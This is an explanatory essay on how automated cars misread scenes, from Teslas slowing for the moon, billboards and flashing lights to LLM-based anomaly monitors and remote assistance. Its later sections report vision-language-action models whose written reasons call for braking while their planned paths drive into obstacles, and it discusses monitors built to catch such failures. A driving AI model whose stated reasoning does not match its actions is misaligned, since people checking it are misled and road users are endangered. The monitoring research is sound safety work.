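Tesla's manual suggests other possible reasons for the steady speed. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the car responds only to lights that the touchscreen draws in bold. It ignores faded ones, which are off to one side or belong to another lane, so a light can appear on the screen without the car reacting to it. Tesla also designed the feature to stop for a light that turns yellow if there is enough distance to do so safely, which implies that the car may drive on if the light is too close. The manual describes a later version of the software, so neither explanation is certain for 2021.

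Neither Tesla nor Elon Musk had responded when SlashGear and the technology site Input published their articles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the case as *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*. The entry describes the slowing as alleged and contains no later explanation or fix.

Well-documented cases of the same kind are rare. A second Tesla owner replied to Nelson with a similar video of the moon, and others said their cars had taken the sun for a red light, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). One owner described such a case on the forum Tesla Motors Club, in *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*. Smoke from fires in southern California had turned the low sun into a small red disc. The car was running a 2020 version of the software and doing 65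 mph on a freeway when it slowed down and showed a red light several times. The post is only one person's account, but the owner estimated that the sun looked about as large as a traffic light seen from 100 feet (30 metres) away.

In the only detailed account of an automated car driving during an eclipse, the developer Torc reported that its car successfully drove through Blacksburg, Virginia, on city streets and a highway while the moon covered 91 percent of the sun. The drive tested how the car coped with changing light, not whether it would mistake the sun for a signal.

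### A lens 33 metres away

The forum user's estimate agrees well with the geometry. For small angles, an object of width d at distance D has an apparent size, in radians, of

θ ≈ d / D

The moon is 3,474 km wide and on average 384,400 km away, so it spans about 0.52 degrees of the sky. A standard 300 mm signal lens spans the same angle when seen from 33 metres away. The sun looks about the same size as the moon.

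The moon also has to be at the right height. A lens 3.6 metres above the camera appears about 6 degrees above the horizontal from 33 metres away. A nearly full moon rises around sunset and reaches that height within about an hour. It also looks yellowest then, because its light crosses more of the atmosphere. The confusion probably requires a bright disc that is low, yellow and straight ahead. This is much less common than the moon itself, which, as Business Insider objected, is a constant and not an extreme case.

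The similarity quickly disappears as the car moves forward. The table is for a car that starts 66 metres from a real signal and travels at 64 mph.

| Time | Distance to the lens | Size of the lens | Height of the lens | Size of the moon | Height of the moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 66 m | 0.26° | 3° | 0.52° | 6° |
| 1.2 s | 33 m | 0.52° | 6° | 0.52° | 6° |
| 1.7 s | 16.5 m | about 1° | 12° | 0.52° | 6° |

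The traffic light's lens doubles in apparent size and in height above the horizontal over the last 16.5 metres, which take 0.6 seconds. The moon's apparent size and height barely change, because 16.5 metres is negligible compared with its distance.

This difference can serve as a check. Let s₁ be the apparent size of a light in one image, and s₂ its size after the car has driven Δ metres towards it. If the light is a stationary object of fixed width, then s₁D = s₂(D − Δ), so its distance at the first image was

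D = Δ · s₂ / (s₂ − s₁)

For the real lens, s₂ is twice s₁ and Δ is 16.5 metres, which gives a distance of 33 metres. For the moon, s₂ equals s₁, so the formula gives no finite distance. The software can also estimate the distance from a single image by assuming the light is a 300 mm lens, so that D = 0.3/s₁. This gives 33 metres in both cases, which matches the first estimate for the real signal but not for the moon.

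The check can work over less than 16.5 metres. If the camera has 25 pixels per degree, the moon is 13 pixels wide. The image of a real lens that looks the same size would grow to 17 pixels after the car travels about 8 metres, which takes a little over a quarter of a second at 64 mph. A signal 150 metres away is harder to check because it is only 3 pixels wide and hardly changes over the same 8 metres, but it also looks much smaller than the moon. A light that looks as large as the moon is either a 300 mm signal within about 33 metres, where the check works quickly, or not a 300 mm signal.

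A detector that examines each image separately cannot make this comparison. Every frame of Nelson's drive contained a yellow disc whose size and position were plausible for a traffic light, so classifying it as one was reasonable on that evidence alone. The software needs to link the detections over time and compare how much the disc grows in the image with the distance driven. The Uber vehicle in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed.

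The sequence on Nelson's screen suggests that something similar happened with the moon. The screen showed 13 lights in about 650 metres of open highway, or one about every 50 metres if they were evenly spaced. The software may have placed each light a short distance ahead, deleted it when the car reached that point, and then detected the moon again as a new light. So many signals on that stretch would be strange, but software can detect the pattern only if it stores the earlier lights.

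The method gives no result while the car is standing still, and haze or glare can distort a lamp's measured size by blurring its edge. The change in the lamp's vertical position in the image is a useful second measurement, although a bump in the road also moves everything in the image up or down.

According to Input, some Tesla fans proposed a more direct remedy, adding the moon's future path to the system. The moon's position is easy to calculate from the time, the place and the direction of travel, but this fix would work only for the moon. Developers would need separate fixes for the sun and for a lamp on a distant tower. The distance check covers all of these because it doesn't depend on what the light is.

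### A map of where signals stand

A second defence is to map the real signals in advance, so that the car's cameras can find them more easily. At Google, Fairfield and Urmson (2011) wrote software that automatically mapped the three-dimensional positions of more than 4,000 signals, as described in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*. The map also records which light controls which movement. They tested the detector on thousands of drives through intersections.

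With such a map, the car determines its position, calculates where each signal should appear in the camera image, and searches for a lit lamp there. On a stretch of highway without mapped signals it doesn't search, so a yellow moon has no effect. Even at an intersection, the map removes most opportunities for error, because a search window of 100 by 100 pixels covers less than 1 percent of an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels.

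This works only if the car knows its position accurately. At 25 pixels per degree, a sideways error of one metre shifts a signal 33 metres away by about 43 pixels, more than three times the width of its lens. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015), in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, pointed out that systems with this accuracy are expensive, while a classifier that searches the whole image is more likely to report false lights. They combined the two approaches.

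Changes to the road are a more serious problem. Maps become outdated when road crews set up temporary signals or move permanent ones. In the example above, the search window is only about 2.3 metres wide at a distance of 33 metres, so a signal moved 3 metres along its arm may fall outside it. A temporary signal at roadworks has no window, and a car that trusted the map completely would drive through its red light. A signal can also be in the right place and working normally but not apply, as when police direct traffic by hand. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this situation contributed to a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo in November 2026.

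Tesla uses map data but gives the cameras priority. Its manual warns that even the latest maps leave out some traffic lights and stop signs, so the feature that stops the car for them relies heavily on the cameras. The manual also warns that the car may not stop for temporary signals at construction areas. A robotaxi operator can survey one city repeatedly, but a company that sells cars nationwide can't assume its map is complete. The car therefore can't dismiss a light its cameras detect just because the map doesn't show one there. If the 2021 software worked the same way, the car could show traffic lights on a highway that had none.

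A map and the distance check are more useful together. Suppose that, on roads without mapped signals, a car meets one real temporary signal per 10,000 miles and ten other lights that look like signals. Only one in 11 detections would be correct. The car would miss every temporary signal if it ignored all these detections, and would make ten needless stops for each necessary one if it braked for them all. If the distance check rejects 95 percent of the false lights and keeps 99 percent of the real ones, about two in three remaining detections would be correct. The car could reasonably slow down for those and alert the driver.

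### Signals on a truck and signs on a billboard

Unlike the moon, some confusing objects are real traffic lights. Business Insider described a clip in which a Tesla misinterpreted a truck carrying traffic lights. The detector labeled the lights correctly but lacked the information that signals on a moving truck don't control traffic. It may not matter whether the lights on such a truck are lit, because Tesla designed its cars to slow down for switched-off signals too.

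The distance check also works here, but for a different reason. It assumes that the lights are stationary, and these are moving with the truck. If the truck is 33 metres ahead and the car gains only one metre on it while driving 16.5 metres, the lights barely grow, and the formula gives a distance of 544 metres. The distance estimated from their size is still about 33 metres. This mismatch shows that they are not ordinary roadside signals. If the truck stops in a queue and the car stops behind it, the check no longer gives an answer.

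A picture of a sign is harder to reject. In April 2021, a Tesla owner found that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road. His video showed that it was reacting to a stop sign printed on a billboard. Because a billboard stands still, the picture grows as the car approaches, exactly as a real object at that distance would. Comparing the distance estimated from the sign's apparent size with the distance estimated from its growth can therefore reveal only a picture that is not life-size. For example, a printed sign 3 metres wide at 120 metres looks as large as a real 75 cm sign at 30 metres, so the two estimates differ by a factor of four.

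Shop signs can cause the same problem even when they don't depict a traffic sign. Soon after Tesla introduced its traffic light and stop sign feature in April 2020, an owner filmed his car mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign. The car slowed on a 40 mph road, then continued. Tesla corrected the error in a later update. Autopilot also mistook red letters on a flag for a red traffic light, according to AI Incident Database's *Report 1399*.

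| Object | How it moves | Distance check | Map of signals and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon or low sun | Stays the same size as the car drives | Reveals the error | Helps where no signal is mapped |
| Signals on a truck | Move with the traffic | Reveals the error while the truck is moving | Helps where no signal is mapped |
| Stop sign on a billboard | Grows like a real sign | Reveals only a picture of the wrong size | Helps if the map of signs is complete |
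| Shop sign | Grows like a real sign | Reveals only a sign of the wrong size | Helps if the map of signs is complete |

Billboards and shop signs stay in the same place, which helps developers. In 2016, Tesla planned to list the bridges and overhead signs that its radar-equipped cars had passed safely. The same method could work for a restaurant sign, since many drivers would override the car at the same location. It would work less well for billboards, because their pictures change, and not at all for the truck, which moves.

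People can also cause such confusions on purpose. Input mentioned an earlier case in which people used a piece of tape to trick Autopilot into speeding up by 50 mph.

### Emergency lights that hide a car

In all these cases, the software reported a signal or sign that did not apply. A flashing emergency light can instead make a detector fail to detect a vehicle.

Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas using Autopilot hit about 16 stationary emergency vehicles, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. Ben Nassi, a security researcher at the university, suspected that flashing lights also contributed, because police cars, ambulances and fire engines all have them despite differing in shape and size. But these vehicles also often stand still in or beside a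 traffic lane, and driver-assistance radar tends to discount stationary objects.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, tested the effect of the lights directly. They mounted a red and blue flasher on a white Honda Civic and filmed the car for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, switching the flasher on halfway through. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame. With the flasher off, the detectors reported a car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With it on, the confidence fluctuated, and in three of the four detectors it sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames it dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

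Light scattered inside the lens had spread over the image and changed the apparent colours of the car. To confirm the link with the flashing, the researchers used a sensor to measure the light from another flasher. The light pulsed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. A car at 130 km/h travels 28 metres during each 0.77-second cycle.

The effect appeared in footage from seven driver-assistance systems and a smartphone, but its strength varied. The researchers tried seven flash patterns on a blue light and seven on a red and blue one. One detector still found the car in about 90 percent of frames with the blue light at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20 percent of frames with the red and blue light. The effect was stronger in the dark, where the same detector's lowest confidence was 0.59, compared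 with 0.95 in bright daylight.

Tracking objects across frames helped less than the case of the moon might suggest. Feldman and colleagues added three common tracking programs, and the confidence fluctuated just as before. A tracker that depends on the detector's score for each frame also loses the vehicle when that score drops. To avoid this, the software would have to keep treating the vehicle as present for at least part of a flash cycle after losing it, on the assumption that a parked fire engine is still there.

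The researchers instead tried to repair the image. Existing programs for removing lens flare improved the pictures but barely improved detection, and they were too slow for driving. Their system, Caracetamol, runs the original detector alongside a copy retrained on night scenes with artificial flashers. Another network removes the flare before the image reaches the copy, and the system combines both detectors' results. For two of the detectors, average confidence rose by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33, with the system running at 30 to 50 frames per second. The gains may be smaller on unfamiliar roads, because the collection of YouTube videos used for testing also supplied training images for the flare remover.

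None of this proves that flashing lights caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detectors and said their findings might not match the real causes. They also did not know whether any carmaker used the detectors they tested. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to emergency lights.

Lowering the confidence threshold would be the simplest remedy. The detector would then find the parked vehicle in more frames, but it would also produce more false positives.

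### Phantom braking

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into needless braking by Teslas. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022). Drivers said their cars braked without warning at highway speed, often several times in one trip. The agency estimated that 416,000 cars were affected.

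In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2024) included the feature that responds to traffic lights and stop signs in its investigation, which also covered reactions to imaginary vehicles. Slowing down for the moon would therefore have fallen within the investigation's scope. For each incident, NHTSA asked Tesla to state how fast the car had been going, how hard it had braked and whether it had detected a target.

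The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla and announced the decision three days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). By then the case covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints made to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, for a combined 25,900 after removing duplicates. It lists 3,547 different vehicles, about 0.5 percent of the cars covered. If that figure covers all the reports, each of these vehicles accounted for about seven on average. The agency found no crashes, injuries or deaths.

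In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was empty. Many drivers described fast, sunny roads with shadows across the surface. The timing in Tesla's data also partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is a plausible cause, though the timing doesn't prove it, because a shadow can look like an obstacle in a camera image but returns no radar echo.

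NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars behind did not come dangerously close. A simple calculation supports the last point. If the car in front loses a speed Δv and the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay t, the gap between them shrinks by

Δv · t

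If a car slows by 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the driver behind slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver following two seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of 63 metres and stays well clear, but one following at 10 metres would hit the car in front.

Reports also became much rarer. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that dealt with unexpected braking, and NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Lower public interest may explain part of the decline, because the agency noted that complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage, so the counts aren't a reliable measure of needless braking per mile.

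The absence of crashes is stronger evidence. By the rule of three, no crashes in 25,900 reports means a crash rate of at most about one in 8,600 reported events, if the reports are representative and no crashes went unrecorded. NHTSA described a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

The result supports the view that some false alarms are acceptable in a Level 2 system. Business Insider had similarly suggested, when writing about the moon, that it was safer for a Tesla to recognise too many traffic lights than too few. Both judgements depend on a driver who can correct the car. Tesla's feature also relies on the driver, since it slows the car for every detected signal, even a green one, until the driver presses the accelerator or the car follows another through the intersection. Pressing the pedal once for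 a false light takes little effort, but at the rate in Nelson's video the driver would have to press it every two seconds.

In August 2024, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to recall 1,200 vehicles because of regulators' concerns about hard braking, Fortune (2024) reported. When a driverless car stops for something that isn't there, no driver can press the accelerator, so the car has to correct the error itself or have a remote operator identify what is ahead.

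## From 2023: language models that judge whether a scene makes sense

Ignoring traffic lights carried on the back of a truck requires knowing what traffic lights are for and why someone might transport them. A detector for unfamiliar input is unlikely to flag such a scene, because trucks and traffic lights are both common in training data.

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) use the term "semantic anomaly" for a misleading combination of individually familiar objects. They proposed checking for such anomalies with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. That text contains much of what people know about trucks and billboards, so the model might recognise a problem that no engineer had listed.

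### Turning the scene into text

Their runtime monitor checks the camera image twice a second. A detector called OWL-ViT searches the image for phrases from a long list, which pairs objects with places such as "near the road". The phrases it finds go to text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI, together with instructions and a worked example. For each object, the model has to answer four questions:

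- Is it common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

In the worked example, a cyclist on the pavement is normal, but a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light. One such object is enough to make the whole scene an anomaly.

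The researchers tested the monitor on 69 drives in the simulator CARLA. Twenty contained only ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. In 16 the car passed a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or poster, and in 18 it met a truck carrying a traffic light. In the other 15, an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train was in the next lane. The researchers compared the monitor with two conventional methods, the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is. They also measured how often each method noticed plain errors by the object detector, such as wrong labels.

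| Method | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Detector errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 100% | 8% | – | – |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The 92 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a single alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. False alarms were counted per image, and in the drives with anomalies, the monitor raised them in 12 percent of ordinary images. Random alarms at that rate would catch 72 percent of anomalies that stay in view for five seconds. The result with perfect descriptions is stronger evidence that the language model can reason about such scenes, because the false alarm rate was 5 percent, and random alarms at that rate would catch only 40 percent of these anomalies.

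Most of the errors came from the descriptions. OWL-ViT sometimes labeled an ordinary stop sign as a picture on a nonexistent billboard, perhaps because of the simulator's lighting. At ordinary traffic lights, the monitor raised an alarm in 46 percent of images. The language model also flagged ordinary objects as hazards, such as "a building by the road", because the building might block the view. Changing the order of the objects in the description could reverse its answer. Even with perfect descriptions, a false alarm rate of 8 percent at two checks a second means one false alarm about every six seconds. Real anomalies are rare, so nearly every alarm would be false.

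The results in the right-hand columns are a reason to combine methods. The language model missed 91 percent of the detector's plain errors, which is unsurprising because it received only a text description of the scene. If the detector mistakes the moon for a traffic light and the text lists a traffic light, nothing in the description seems odd.

### A fast check and a slow answer

Language models that write out their reasoning can take several seconds, which a moving vehicle may not have. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the work between a fast check and a slow one.

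The fast check uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar descriptions have similar lists. The vehicle stores the embeddings eᵢ of scenes it has already handled well and compares each new embedding e with them:

s(e) = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|)

The score is close to −1 if the vehicle has encountered something very similar before, and higher if it hasn't. A score higher than 95 percent of those for ordinary scenes raises an alarm, which triggers a larger language model to decide whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use.

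Meanwhile, the planner has to keep the fallbacks possible. For a delivery drone, these might be landing in a field or in a car park. The planner calculates a complete path to each one but forces all the paths to begin with the same K control steps u:

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for every pair of fallbacks i, j and every step k up to K

The drone can fly this shared part before the model chooses a fallback. If the model answers within K steps, the drone can still reach every fallback. The drone usually slows down while it waits, because a slower vehicle has more options.

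In the simulation, each plan covered 4 seconds. The researchers allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, which left 2.5 seconds to reach the chosen fallback location. At its average speed of about 2.5 m/s, the drone would travel less than 4 metres while waiting. It reached the chosen location in all 500 scenarios. A planner that kept fallbacks open but did not allow for the delay succeeded in 23 percent of cases, and one that began searching for a fallback only after the danger was detected succeeded in 15 percent.

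The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives in time, and on real drone hardware it often would not have met the 1.5-second limit. The fast check took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5 needed 3.1 seconds on average over an internet connection, and GPT-4 needed 18.9. A car travels much faster than the drone, so the delay costs it more. If it keeps its speed v while waiting for t seconds and then brakes at a, it needs a distance of

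d = v·t + v² / 2a

The table uses braking at 5 m/s².

| Waiting time | Source of the figure | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | Fast check | 20 m | 132 m |
| 1.5 s | Limit in the simulation | 40 m | 185 m |
| 3.1 s | GPT-3.5 | 62 m | 242 m |
| 18.9 s | GPT-4 | 282 m | 812 m |

The design also depends on the fast check, because scenes that look familiar never reach the slow model. In CARLA, with correct lists of objects, the best embedding caught 95 percent of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. An embedding computed directly from the image did nearly as well, but its false alarm rate rose to 57 percent when the stored images came from different routes, because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery as well as unfamiliar situations.

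### General knowledge in the driving system

Developers have since moved from language models that read descriptions to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They mainly argue that these models' general knowledge covers situations nobody thought to list. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher showed Google's Gemini correctly identifying a rare road scene and argued that such models generalise well to rare events.

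Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a two-speed design for its robotaxis. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions. A second component, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it may be clear. A system that only looks for free space could drive past, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Both components feed the network that plans the path, and a separate layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

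Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as "too slow for real-time control" and lacking enough spatial awareness on their own. They supply "hints", for instance about a police officer's hand signals, while the fast network controls the vehicle. Neither account gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate for the hints, so outsiders can't judge how often they help.

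Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives the language model a larger role by presenting a vision-language-action model, which turns images into a driving path as well as text. The model receives images from several cameras and data on the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation that links what it has detected to a driving decision, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds. Nvidia argues that written reasons let the model evaluate alternatives before acting and let people or other software check the decision. Planning accuracy on difficult cases was up to 12 percent better than with a version that produced only paths, and in simulation the car left the road 35 percent less often.

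The complete calculation took 99 milliseconds in a test car. A car at 130 km/h travels 3.6 metres in that time. Delay is therefore much less of a problem for a compact model built for driving than it was for GPT-4 in 2024, but it is still a problem for larger models and longer explanations.

### Twelve hours of rare scenes

Ordinary recordings are of little use for testing such models because they contain very few unusual events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 clips of rare scenes from Waymo's recordings, about 12 hours in total, including flooded roads, roadside fires, animals and people directing traffic. Automatic rules and Gemini flagged 0.1 percent of one 6.4-million-mile batch as unusual, and human reviewers kept 0.03 percent of the batch.

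A rare scene may have several good solutions, so the researchers didn't simply measure how closely a model copied the original driver. Experts rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path receives the rating s of a nearby expert-rated path, reduced if the two are too far apart:

score = s · 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the distance between the paths divided by the permitted distance, and the final score cannot fall below 4. For a car travelling at 40 km/h or more, the permitted distance after three seconds is 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. If one path is rated 10, a path 5 metres ahead of it scores 5.6 at that moment, while a path 3 metres ahead still scores 10. Being 3 metres further ahead could mean hitting an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it, so a high score does not prove that the driving is safe.

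Poutine scored 7.99, the highest of the published systems. It writes out its reasoning, as do HMVLM (7.74) and AutoVLA (7.56). UniPlan, which has no language model, scored 7.78. A language model's general knowledge therefore gave at most a small advantage on this test, and part of Poutine's lead may come from training that directly rewarded a high score.

*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added labels to 416,119 images from the collection. The labels link the object that matters to the reason for a decision and to the action. Training on them shortened the models' explanations and saved an average of 0.32 seconds per image.

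### Stating the hazard and driving into it

A written reason is useful as a safety check only if it matches what the car does. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReactBench-AD* by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, on the path the original car had taken. They added the object's shadow and changed nothing else, so any difference in the planned path had to come from the object. The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and would have reached the object in half a second to two seconds.

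The six models tested included two later versions of Nvidia's system, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. Four of the six barely reacted, and when they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h on average. The Alpamayo models did better, but even in the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62 percent of the planned paths were unsafe. Excluding cases where even full braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the improvements.

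The written reasons were much better than the paths. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, both Alpamayo models generated reasons that mentioned the person and called for slowing or stopping. The reasons were worse for parked cars, which Alpamayo 1.5 described as stationary in only 33 percent of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24 percent.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for the cause in Alpamayo 1.5. One of them, Marco Pavone, works at Nvidia and helped develop the language-model monitors of 2023 and 2024. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58 percent of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple program could detect obstacles almost perfectly from the model's internal image data. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead sideways across the lane. The share of explanations calling for a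 stop rose from 10 to 99 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

The plan depended mostly on how fast the car had been travelling. Removing that information changed the planned speed and distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. This could plausibly result from learning from ordinary driving, where a car's speed usually changes little over a few seconds. Standard tests missed the problem because good drivers rarely head straight for a stationary obstacle.

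Letting the model replan as the car approached did not solve the problem. In 24 simulated scenes, adding a stationary vehicle raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid a crash.

The researchers could correct much of this without retraining. Alpamayo starts with a rough path x and refines it in small steps v. They added a term that pushes the path away from the obstacle at each step:

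xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − η∇E(xₖ)

E is large if the path enters the obstacle, and η sets the strength of the push. With the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58 to 15 percent. At new locations, with the position estimated from the model's own image data, the share fell from 65 to 12 percent. The researchers don't yet know whether this estimate remains reliable in surroundings that look very different.

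Another remedy is to monitor the car's actions from outside. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, show a vision-language model a video without its outcome and ask what the car should do. The monitor then compares the answer with the car's actual movement. A strange scene causes no alarm if the car handles it correctly, which addresses one source of false alarms in the 2023 monitor. On 235 generated clips, the monitor detected 77 percent of wrong actions, compared with 54 percent for a model that judged the video in a single step. False alarms rose from 7 to 12 percent, which is far too many for continuous use on the road.

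### What extra thinking time does not fix

All these monitors also depend on how well the model interprets the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with images. Visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. On the road, a model that makes such errors could misjudge which lane a row of cones closes or where an officer is pointing.

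The best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, so these errors are infrequent. The researchers had selected questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, and the images were not specifically about driving. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, although a second one attributed almost the same share to perception. Even so, an error rate of a few percent on easy questions is high for a component that has to interpret a road scene correctly every time.

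More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of question groups it answered with complete consistency by 42 percentage points in mathematics and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3 points in vision. This limits a two-speed design, in which slowing the car gives the larger model more time to interpret a scene. The extra seconds may not help if the model has located an object incorrectly.

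In 8 percent of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made this one different. A car that stops for the lights on a truck makes a similar mistake. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, DriveBench, in which vision-language models answered driving questions about as well without the image as with it. A model's plausible explanation of a road scene may therefore reflect what is usual on roads more than what the camera shows.

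### Generated floods and tornadoes

More examples of rare scenes could improve perception and reactions, but a fleet may record very few of them. Developers have begun to generate them with world models, which produce a scene and calculate how it changes as the car moves through it. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the positions of other road users, or make the car take a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

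Artificial scenes don't have to be perfect to be useful for training. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained one of their six models, ReCogDrive, on scenes with inserted objects, which were not fully photorealistic. For each hazard they calculated the braking needed to stop one metre short of it:

a = min(v² / 2Δs, 8 m/s²)

Here Δs is the distance to the stopping point. A third of the training scenes contained objects beside the car's path and another third were unaltered, so that the model would not learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. The researchers then tested the model on real images of nearly stationary vehicles, changing only the speed reported to it. The improvement carried over to these images, where the share of safe paths rose from 7 to 54 percent with almost no loss in ordinary driving, though nearly half the paths were still unsafe.

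Using generated scenes as a safety test requires much greater accuracy. A generated flood, like the polished tanker in the earlier example, has to cause the same errors in the simulated sensors as a real one would, including any gaps that still water leaves in the lidar data. The water's depth matters too, and engineers have to specify it because an image of the surface doesn't show it.

Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely its simulations match reality. *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* points out that the benefit depends on how accurately Genie 3 can simulate the real world. Waymo says its results are most realistic when the world model converts an ordinary video of a real place, so engineers could test it on such videos. They could record real floods with both cameras and lidar, give the world model only the camera video, and compare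 the lidar data it generates with the real recording. They could also run the driving software on both versions. If the software made the same decision on both versions in all of 100 independent pairs, then by the rule of three the rate of disagreement would be below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for floods like those in the recordings.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) also starts from real footage, turning single-camera videos of rare events into multi-camera scenes. Driving models handled rare events better after training on these scenes, but they were tested in another simulator, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to the road.

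Nobody is likely to have a hundred lidar recordings of tornadoes, so engineers can check only parts of a generated tornado scene, such as how heavy rain affects each sensor. If the car drives towards the tornado, they can examine and correct that decision even if the scene is inaccurate. They learn much less if the car turns around, because a real tornado might look different to its sensors.

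## 2023 to 2025: driverless cars that stop and ask for help

Waymo's cars carry a vision-language model for strange scenes, but the company, like every large robotaxi operator, also pays people to interpret such scenes remotely. A Level 4 car has no driver to hand over to, so it sends requests for help to these remote assistance staff.

### How a car gets an answer

When a robotaxi reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, its software may be unable to determine which lane they close. The car then sends a question to an assistance centre and slows or stops if necessary. An agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can confirm which lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane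 or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data and may reject it. If no answer gets the car moving, a roadside crew collects it.

While the car waits for an agent to reply, its software keeps working on the problem. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies, often because the scene has changed. Waymo said the average wait is "a matter of seconds".

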